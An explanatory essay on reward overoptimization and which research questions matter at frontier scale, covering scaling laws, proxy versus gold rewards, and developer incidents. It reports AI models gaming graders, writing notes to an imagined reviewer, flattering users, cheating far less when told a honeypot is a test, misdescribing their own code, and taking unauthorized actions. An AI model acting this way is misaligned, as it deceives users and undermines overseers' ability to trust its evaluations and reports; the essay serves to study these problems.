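# Which reward overoptimization questions most need answers at frontier scale

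## What is reward overoptimization and how is it measured?

Reward overoptimization occurs when developers train an AI system to raise its score past the point where doing so improves its answers. The score keeps climbing, but the real quality levels off or falls. This can happen because training a language model takes far more judgments of its answers than people can supply by hand, so developers automate the judging, and the automated score only approximates the quality they want. The pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target.

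Reward overoptimization resembles overfitting, but Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes the two. An overfitted model scores well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones, under the same metric. With overoptimization, the model scores well on new examples too, but the metric itself is flawed. A typical result is a long, confident answer that scores well but helps the user no more than a short one would have.

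### How training against a score works

Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, a scorer gives each response a number called the *proxy reward*, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The developer's goals influence this training only through the proxy reward.

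For chat models, that number usually came from a *reward model*. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a second language model, with a final layer that outputs a single number, learns to predict their picks. The common assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores one point higher, people prefer it about 73% of the time. Training a policy on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

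Some tasks have no single right answer, but an expert can list the qualities of a good response. For these tasks, developers write a rubric and have a language model grade each response against it, which gives a *rubric reward*. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes how this reward is calculated for the medical benchmark HealthBench. Each criterion has a weight, positive for things a response should do and negative for things it shouldn't. The language model marks each criterion yes or no, and the reward is the sum of the weights marked yes divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, if the criteria are worth +5, +3 and −4, a response marked yes on only the first and third gets (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

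For mathematics and code, a program called a *verifier* can grade the output. It compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against a test suite, and returns a *verifiable reward*. A wrong output that the verifier accepts is a *false positive*. This kind of reward is more reliable than a learned score, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, still count verifiers among the imperfect proxies, because a verifier that sees only the final answer can't tell a sound derivation from a lucky guess with reasoning made up to match.

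Current training runs mix these sources, but they rely less on reward models than earlier runs did. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with rubrics and used the policy network itself as the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 as other systems whose developers report using rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a model judge supplies four of the five rewards and hidden tests supply the other. This shift makes existing research somewhat harder to apply, because the best-known measurements of overoptimization concern conventional reward models.

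### Proxy, gold and distance

Experimenters cannot detect overoptimization from the proxy reward alone, because it keeps rising throughout. They need a second score, called the *gold reward*, that stands in for the quality people really want and that the policy never trains on. Human raters would be the natural choice, but they are expensive, so experimenters often use a stronger automatic scorer instead. Plesner and colleagues, for instance, had three frontier models grade their finished policies. They call these judges "golden verifiers" and acknowledge that they are imperfect. Two human experts reviewed 50 verdicts from one of the judges and found no errors, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

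The experimenter also has to measure how much optimization has been applied. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* between the trained policy and a reference policy, generally the model before reinforcement learning. To estimate it, the experimenter samples many responses from the trained policy, divides each response's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference policy, and takes the natural logarithm of that ratio. The average of these logarithms estimates the KL divergence in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical. At 20 nats, a typical response is roughly half a billion times as probable as it was under the reference policy. Over a response of 200 tokens (word fragments), that is a tenth of a nat per token, which makes each token about 10% more probable on average.

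*Best-of-N* applies optimization pressure without any training. The policy generates N responses, the proxy scores them, and the experimenter keeps the highest-scoring one. The KL divergence from the original policy is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6 nats for N = 1,000 and 10 nats for N = 60,000. Because the divergence grows only logarithmically with N, reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original policy because each update builds on the last.

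### The experiment of 2022

The founding measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The team, working at OpenAI, wanted curves clean enough to fit equations to, but human labels were too expensive for that. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true measure of quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The team set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies from the GPT-3 family against these proxies, using best-of-N and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured how the gold score changed.

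The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and 6 billion in the rest. The team also varied the size of the proxy, the number of comparisons used to train it, the optimization method and the strength of a penalty on KL divergence. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

One prompt in the best-of-N runs was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the response with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With 100 samples, it was a passage about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With 30,000 samples, it was a pothole, a good answer that scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model. Single prompts are noisy like this, and the trend appears only in the average over many.

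In the average it is very regular. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. Two formulas fit the curves:

- best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward improves and b sets how fast that improvement erodes. Each formula has its own a and b, which depend on the proxy and its data. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and the team says it probably fails near that point.

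With a = 1 and b = 0.4 in the second formula, the gold reward R peaks where its slope, a − b·ln d − b, reaches zero. This happens at d = exp(a/b − 1) = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The peak gold reward is b·d, or about 1.8 standard deviations of the gold scores.

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (half the best d) | 5 | 1.5 |
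| 4.5 (the peak) | 20 | 1.8 |
| 9.0 (twice the best d) | 80 | 1.1 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

At twice the best distance, the policy has lost almost two fifths of its peak gain, and at 148 nats it has lost all of it, even though the proxy reward has risen throughout. For any a and b in this law, half the best d keeps 85% of the peak gain and twice the best d keeps 61%, so stopping too early does less harm than stopping too late. The position of the peak is much more sensitive to a and b because it depends exponentially on a/b. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106. A developer who took b from a small run and got it slightly wrong could badly misjudge how long a large run can safely continue.

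Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed about constant across proxy sizes while b fell smoothly. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They propose that the achievable gain grows as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. More data therefore raises the limit on this gain very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, their full range, raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%. The evidence for the exact formula is less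 decisive than the fit suggests, because a plain logarithm fits the smallest proxy almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). They also trained no policies, and instead used best-of-N and reweighted responses they had already sampled.

The comparison of policy sizes is the 2022 result most relevant to large models, but it also has the least evidence behind it, with only two sizes a factor of five apart. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization. Gao and colleagues had thought a larger policy might overoptimize sooner, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too. Taken at face value, this is good news. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found a less regular pattern in open Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.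 At similar KL divergences, the 2.8-billion model overoptimized severely, while the smallest and largest did not immediately collapse.

KL divergence also has limits as a measure of optimization. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe number of nats for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead.

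### Three problems that share a name

*Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term similarly, for unintended solutions that earn a high reward. In practice, writers use both "reward hacking" and "overoptimization" for several different problems, which have different remedies.

Sometimes the reward measures the wrong thing from the start. In an old example, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points, and never finished the race. Counting the points more accurately would not have helped. The equivalent for language models is a human rater who prefers answers that merely look right. Gao and colleagues could not study this problem because their design defines the gold model's scores as the truth. They name this as the main limitation of their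 work.

Past the peak, further optimization lowers the gold reward because the proxy tracks it fairly well near the reference policy but poorly further out. Independent noise alone does not cause this decline. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, then two extra points of proxy reward bring one extra point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward never falls. For it to fall, the relationship between the proxy and the gold reward has to break down. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses drifting away from anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well beyond the point where length helps. Stopping earlier and using a better reward model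 both reduce this problem, but neither does much for a reward that measures the wrong thing.

A policy can also exploit a checker deliberately, by forming some representation of its grader and acting on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes a hand-picked transcript from a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model. The user asks for an odd number, a block of metadata reveals that the grader rewards even ones, and the model disregards the user's request. The broader tendency to work out what the grader rewards and provide it across tasks is called *reward-seeking*. Højmark and colleagues exclude the CoastRunners boat because it had no notion of a grader, but they acknowledge that the boundary isn't sharp. Gao and colleagues thought their own policies were too weak for such strategies and warned that their scaling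 laws might stop holding once models became capable of them.

A peak followed by a fall in the gold reward is good evidence of overoptimization, but a model can exploit its reward without producing that pattern. In four test environments, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found shortcuts, such as behaving safely only in situations that look like tests, that became more common while the ordinary performance score in some cases held steady or improved. In those cases, an experimenter who tracked only that score would have missed the problem.

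### What frontier scale adds

*Frontier scale* here means the leading laboratories' largest production runs. These runs differ from the 2022 experiment in the policy's capability, the amount of reinforcement learning and the variety of tasks. Some of these differences could increase overoptimization while others reduce it.

More capable policies search better. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, proves in an abstract model that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. The paper also shows that if the agent's capabilities are suitably constrained, even a poor proxy can leave things better than before. Experiments are needed to establish where actual language models sit between those two regimes, and the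 2022 results, which cover only two policy sizes, are not enough.

The amount of reinforcement learning has grown a great deal. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and at firms that build training tasks for a piece published by the research group Epoch AI. They cite an estimate of about $2,400 of computing per task in a training run. More training moves the policy further from the reference policy and gives it more chances to find a flaw in a grader. It may also change what the policy learns. Højmark and colleagues tested successive checkpoints of an o3 run that had no safety training and found that the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers generally increased during the run.

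Variety in training tasks may also matter because a habit of working out what graders reward helps on every task, unlike a trick that fools only one grader. The interviews describe training spreading from mathematics and coding into office work such as spreadsheets, expense reports and customer databases, each with its own graders. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even from a low starting probability. This effect is still a hypothesis about real training, and an experiment on a single task could not test it.

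### The open questions and how to rank them

Seven questions come out of this, and all of them bear on how laboratories train their largest models:

- Does overoptimization still occur in deployed frontier models?
- Does a *refreshed* reward model, one that developers retrain or update on judgments of the current policy's outputs, remove the problem or only postpone it?
- Do *ensembles* (several reward models scoring together, often with a penalty where they disagree) hold up against a capable policy?
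- Do limits on how far the policy may move from its reference hold up?
- Do language-model judges with rubrics fail in the same way as reward models?
- Is the hacking of verifiable rewards a separate problem?
- Does reward hacking grow or shrink as models and training scale up?

Large runs are expensive and few people can carry them out, so a question should rank near the top only if it does well on three tests.

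One criterion for prioritizing a question is whether its answer would change what a developer does. A laboratory needs to know whether refreshing the reward model works to decide how much to spend on new labels in the middle of a run. Knowing whether ln d or a small power of d better describes the reinforcement learning curve would change little in practice.

Another criterion is how uncertain the answer is now. The finding that larger reward models trained on more data better resist overoptimization is about as well supported as any in the field, so demonstrating it again with more compute would change few minds.

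The last is whether the answer depends on scale. If the same thing happens at one billion parameters and at a trillion, a university group can find the answer, and parts of some of the seven questions are like that. But if the answer depends on a policy's ability to recognise its grader and plan around it, experiments on models without that ability can't answer the question.

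## Does it still occur in deployed frontier models?

Developers' own documents show that reward hacking still occurs in deployed frontier models. OpenAI has released models with habits they learned from a faulty reward, and in 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of a production run because the model was gaming its rewards. Overoptimization in the strict sense is harder to establish because none of these documents plots the gold reward.

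### The goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" 52%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

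Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had standing instructions to be playful, enthusiastic and "unapologetically nerdy". Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

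Instructions like those could produce some whimsy on their own. To see whether training was also responsible, OpenAI took responses that the policy had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the creature responses higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

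That percentage counts datasets, and OpenAI gives neither their number nor the size of the advantage. A reward unaffected by goblins would still favour them in about half the datasets by chance. It takes at least 21 datasets to get 76.2% (16 out of 21), and with 21, such a reward would reach 76.2% or more about once in 75 tries. OpenAI also picked this reward out of several, which makes a fluke somewhat more likely. The count alone is therefore decent but not overwhelming evidence. Together with the clustering in Nerdy responses, it makes a convincing case.

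The habit didn't stay where OpenAI had rewarded it. The Nerdy reward applied only when the training prompt asked for that personality, yet as mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. There was a second route too. OpenAI reuses some model-written responses for supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training in which a model learns to imitate examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many goblins and gremlins, and further digging identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics as well. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

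OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. Fixing a reward in the middle of a model's development doesn't remove the behavior it reinforced once the model's outputs have become training data.

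MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes the goblins among its cases of reward hacking, but OpenAI didn't report enough to tell whether they are also a case of overoptimization. The reward may have been wrong from the start, giving points for creatures that never improved an answer, in which case any amount of training would have pushed the model in the wrong direction. Or an occasional goblin may have made a nerdy answer more fun, and training continued far past the point where more of them helped. OpenAI's remark that a single "little goblin" could be "harmless, even charming" fits the second explanation. Finding out would require asking people to rate the quality of Nerdy responses from successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Ratings that rose and then fell would indicate overoptimization, while ratings that never rose would indicate a bad reward. OpenAI instead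 tracked the number of goblins, which doesn't measure quality.

Even those ratings might miss the fault, because it lies mostly in repetition across responses. A rater who sees one answer with a goblin in it may well approve, but a person who uses ChatGPT every day gets tired of seeing the goblin each time. Reward models score responses one at a time, and so do the gold rewards in the usual experiments, including the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. Raters would need to read many responses from the same model to catch this kind of failure.

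### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

A year before the goblin post, OpenAI had a more serious failure with a reward built on its users' approval. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and patched the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

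OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Among other changes, it also altered the use of memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

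A modest change in how reward signals are weighted can make training favor flattery. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a flattering answer gains one point on the thumbs signal and loses half a point on the primary reward, and the two weights add up to one. With a weight of 0.3 on thumbs, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.05 points. With a weight of 0.4, it raises the total by 0.1, so training pushes steadily towards flattery even though each signal scores it the same as before.

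Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users given the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they weren't explicitly checking for sycophancy, and no evaluation measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive test results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

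The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Much of that measures the same kind of momentary approval that the new reward had trained the policy to win, so a policy that had learned to win it would be expected to pass. In the terms of the 2022 experiment, OpenAI was checking the proxy against something close to a copy of it. The expert testers, who did notice a problem, were the closest thing OpenAI had to a gold reward.

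This looks more like a reward that measured the wrong thing than a good reward optimized too hard, since people do click thumbs-up on flattery. But OpenAI also says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Giving the signal less weight might have improved the model. OpenAI could test that by training versions with several weights and asking users weeks later how well each had served them. Its first statement promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who called including thumbs-up data at all "risky", arguing that nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

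Of these accounts, this episode is the closest to training on live product traffic, though it isn't a continuous loop. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, each with new post-training and a round of tests before launch. In April 2025 the human testers objected before the launch, but OpenAI changed its decision only after a weekend of public use. A system that retrained itself on clicks every day would receive the same flawed signal and leave people much less time to object.

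### What Anthropic found in its training runs

The goblins and the flattery came from rewards for style and approval. The best public account of problems in a production run with a wider range of tasks is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026). Anthropic published it after several incidents in which Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during security tests. The company suspects that flaws in its training environments (each a task with its tools and grader) contributed, and tested this in part by deliberately training a model on hackable environments.

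In February 2026, during reinforcement learning on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, but the model had started writing these notes in environments that didn't. It also repeatedly gamed a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training.

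The caveats are the closest thing to textbook overoptimization in any of these accounts. A caveat often makes an answer more honest, so rewarding caveats is right up to a point, but the policy kept adding them past that point. Anthropic gives no curve showing where it was. The notes to the reviewer are more worrying, because addressing a reviewer nobody has mentioned looks like a step towards reward-seeking, which patching one grader wouldn't remove.

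Anthropic detected a tendency to reward hack in Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, only late in training. Afterwards it built up its monitoring from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, every flag needed a human decision, and hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than staff could fix them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the monitoring system and required every fixed environment to pass a new review before going back into training.

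During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix. This figure includes environments with broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as hackable graders, and it doesn't measure how often the model attempted to hack rewards. It could also understate the number of flawed environments, because Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left bad environments in training for longer.

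Nine days later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) made the stronger claim that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning "becomes harder as models advance", and credited the point to the August post. The August post documents a narrower problem. Environments were multiplying faster than people could check them, which would have happened even if the models had stopped improving. More capable models may also find flaws that weaker ones would miss, but a backlog of unreviewed environments is not evidence of that. The distinction matters because a company can clear a backlog by hiring reviewers or slowing down.

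Anthropic also discovered that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is really doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* puts the share of faulty environments at 8% and argues that an audit of 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have exposed the bug. This matters for counting reward hacks because monitors often rely on the chain of thought. If training has taught a model to leave its intentions out, the measured rate of hacking falls even if the actual rate doesn't.

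Anthropic has published more about this than most developers, but others have the problem too. NIST notes that frontier model developers describe trying to prevent reward hacking during training on coding tasks, and to measure and reduce it in released models.

### The published rates

Developers publish measured rates of reward hacking in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For the Mythos Preview card, as summarized in *Reward Hacking*, Anthropic gave the model coding problems with no legitimate solution and counted how often it hacked instead of saying that the problem couldn't be solved. The model hacked 37.5% of the time with no special instruction and still hacked 20.0% of the time when the prompt told it not to. Both rates were lower than for any earlier Claude model. Because every problem in the test is impossible, these rates can't be converted into a rate for ordinary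 work.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Their system card covers hacking during training and behaviour on impossible tasks in separate sections, as Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows. This separation is sensible because hacking during training depends on flaws in the environments, so a developer can reduce it by repairing graders without changing the model's tendency to cheat. Impossible tasks measure that tendency better because they keep the incentive to cheat constant.

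They do so only if the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, and there is direct reason to doubt this for Fable 5.2. In a quick outside study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran the model on a benchmark of honeypots, which are environments with a tempting shortcut planted in them. For one honeypot where the model cheated, peralice then added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

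| Model | Test | Plain prompt | Prompt with an added line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems (*Reward Hacking*) | 37.5% | 20.0% (told not to hack) |
| Fable 5.1 | One honeypot (peralice) | 57% | 53% (told it is a test) |
| Fable 5.2 | The same honeypot | 34% | 7% (told it is a test) |
| Opus 5.5 | Whole honeypot benchmark | about 30% | – |
| Fable 5.2 | Whole honeypot benchmark | about 10% | – |

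The line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1 and cut Fable 5.2's cheating by four fifths. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of the honeypots, and two environments account for most of its 10% average. Its explanations misdescribed its own code, giving slightly different numbers from the ones it had used, but they sounded so honest that peralice at first thought even the cheating the grader had marked was a grader bug. Fable 5.2 also exploited an unintentionally flawed task from an ordinary coding benchmark. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively thinks that Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the big improvement is limited to a recognizable kind of trap.

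Anthropic's own measurements support this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws on the Mythos 5.2 system card, for which investigators examined the model's internal activity during behavioural audits. They found that in 43% of the transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. On peralice's one honeypot, the change was 27 percentage points towards better behaviour. One environment can't represent the whole card, but it shows that the effect can be large enough to obscure the differences between models.

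In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That may well be true, but after Fable 5.2, a falling rate is good news only when the tester has checked that the model would behave the same way if it didn't know it was being tested.

### What a developer would have to publish

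A developer could measure the missing gold curve without another training run. Anthropic's rollback shows that laboratories save checkpoints during training. The developer could take 20 checkpoints from a finished run, sample 500 responses from each, and have people rate the responses without knowing which checkpoint produced them. This would require 10,000 ratings, a tenth as many as the comparisons Gao and colleagues generated in 2022, though expert ratings of long coding tasks would cost far more than ratings of chat answers. Plotting the ratings against the proxy reward would show whether and when quality began to fall.

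Finding the cause of a downturn takes a control run, which is expensive at this scale. OpenAI has good evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the goblins, but it doesn't report retraining GPT-5.4 without that reward to see whether they disappeared. The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. Smaller experiments, such as the controlled retraining studies, can vary one thing at a time, which is the main reason to run them despite their size.

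The published cases are also not a fair sample, because they were easy to notice. Users noticed the flattery within days, and employees kept running into goblins, although OpenAI says no evaluation collapsed and no training metric spiked to reveal them. Mild overoptimization would make answers slightly worse in ways people rarely notice, so it would lead to no complaints and no blog post. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports something similar. It says that current models seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual and writing work, and that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behave much worse in practice than their system cards would suggest. This is one person's impression, but it concerns work that no program can grade, for which a published hacking rate is therefore least likely to exist.

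Developers' accounts also change as they investigate further. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic described its security incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Six weeks later it withdrew that interpretation, saying it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own words. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed a January incident, which staff found only while assembling files for an outside investigator.

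## Does retraining the reward model on new outputs remove it?

In small experiments, retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs greatly reduces overoptimization but rarely eliminates it. It works best when the labels are accurate, the reward model is large enough to learn from them, and the developer keeps the old labels when adding new ones. But the main experiments all use a rater at least as capable as the policy, and developers of the strongest models may soon have no such rater.

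### How the loop works

Developers repeat four steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. Raters pick the better response in each pair.
3. The developer trains the reward model on those choices.
4. The developer optimizes the policy against the new reward model, then returns to step 1.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Claude and the Llama series among the systems that developers have trained by retraining the reward model on new outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trace the practice to Anthropic researchers in 2022, whose reward model was unreliable for high-scoring responses because it had been trained on so few of them.

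Retraining should help because it adds the policy's new outputs to the reward model's training data. For example, if a reward model has learned to favour length, the policy may start writing 900-word answers. When raters compare one of these with a 600-word answer and pick the shorter, the training data then includes examples of answers that are too long.

More labels on the original policy's answers wouldn't necessarily have the same effect. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that RLHF with a fixed reward model may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. A reward model that can't be right everywhere will be most accurate on the outputs most common in its training data, which come from a policy the developer no longer uses.

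Their alternative that needs no new data is to keep the old labels and give more weight to the responses that the current policy is likely to write. In their experiments, this led to a higher final reward. But reweighting can't supply labels for kinds of responses that the original policy never wrote.

### Four rounds with small models

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds, using models small enough that they could repeat most configurations with eight random seeds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and served as the gold reward. In each round, they added labels for 1,000 prompts, trained a new proxy from the same starting checkpoint, and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps.

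In the first round, the policy overoptimized badly, and its gold score fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, provided the team reset the policy at the start of each round. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but for most methods the improvement diminished after the third.

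Some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design the team tried, and the average scores don't show all of it. The full distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round, though fastest in the first. Each new reward model therefore lets the policy improve further before overoptimization returns.

The team also tried three ways of choosing labels for each new reward model: only the latest round's labels, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or every label so far. Using every label worked best, but by the fourth round that meant labels for 4,000 prompts instead of 1,000, and a larger dataset helps even when none of it is fresh. The variant with only the latest labels is more informative because each of its reward models trains on as many labels as the first one did. It did much better than the first round at high KL divergence, which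 suggests that fresh labels help in their own right. However, it was run with only four seeds, the fewest of any variant.

The choice of starting policy for each round mattered just as much. The safest option was to restart from the supervised model, as it was before any reinforcement learning. When the team instead continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. With resets and the same labelling scheme, results improved every round. A compromise that averaged the weights of the old and new policies did better over time, but it couldn't recover performance in the runs that had overoptimized most.

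One likely reason is that a heavily optimized policy writes less varied responses. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy sometimes produces, so a better reward model helps little if good responses have become very rare. Developers have also seen bad habits outlast their cause in production, as OpenAI did with its goblins. Anthropic did a partial reset when it went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, and Wolf's results suggest this was sensible. Going all the way back to the supervised model would be far more expensive in a large run, because it discards everything the policy has learned from reinforcement learning.

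All of these results come from a policy that is very small by current standards. Wolf and colleagues justify using such a small policy partly by citing Gao and colleagues, who compared two policy sizes. That comparison is weak support for extending the results to frontier models.

### The policy writes its grader's training data

Retraining also gives the policy some influence over its own grader. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that ignoring this influence can make the loop fail. They treat the loop as a game in which the policy moves first, by choosing what to write, and the reward model responds by fitting the labels on those outputs. In this game, a policy that took account of the reward model's response would maximize

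effective reward(x, y) = r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the proxy reward. I(x, y) is the response's *influence*, or how the reward model's parameters would shift if that response counted slightly more in its training data. The vector g is the direction of parameter change that would raise the average score of the policy's outputs. The product of the two, the *steering term*, measures how much training the reward model on this response would raise or lower the policy's later scores.

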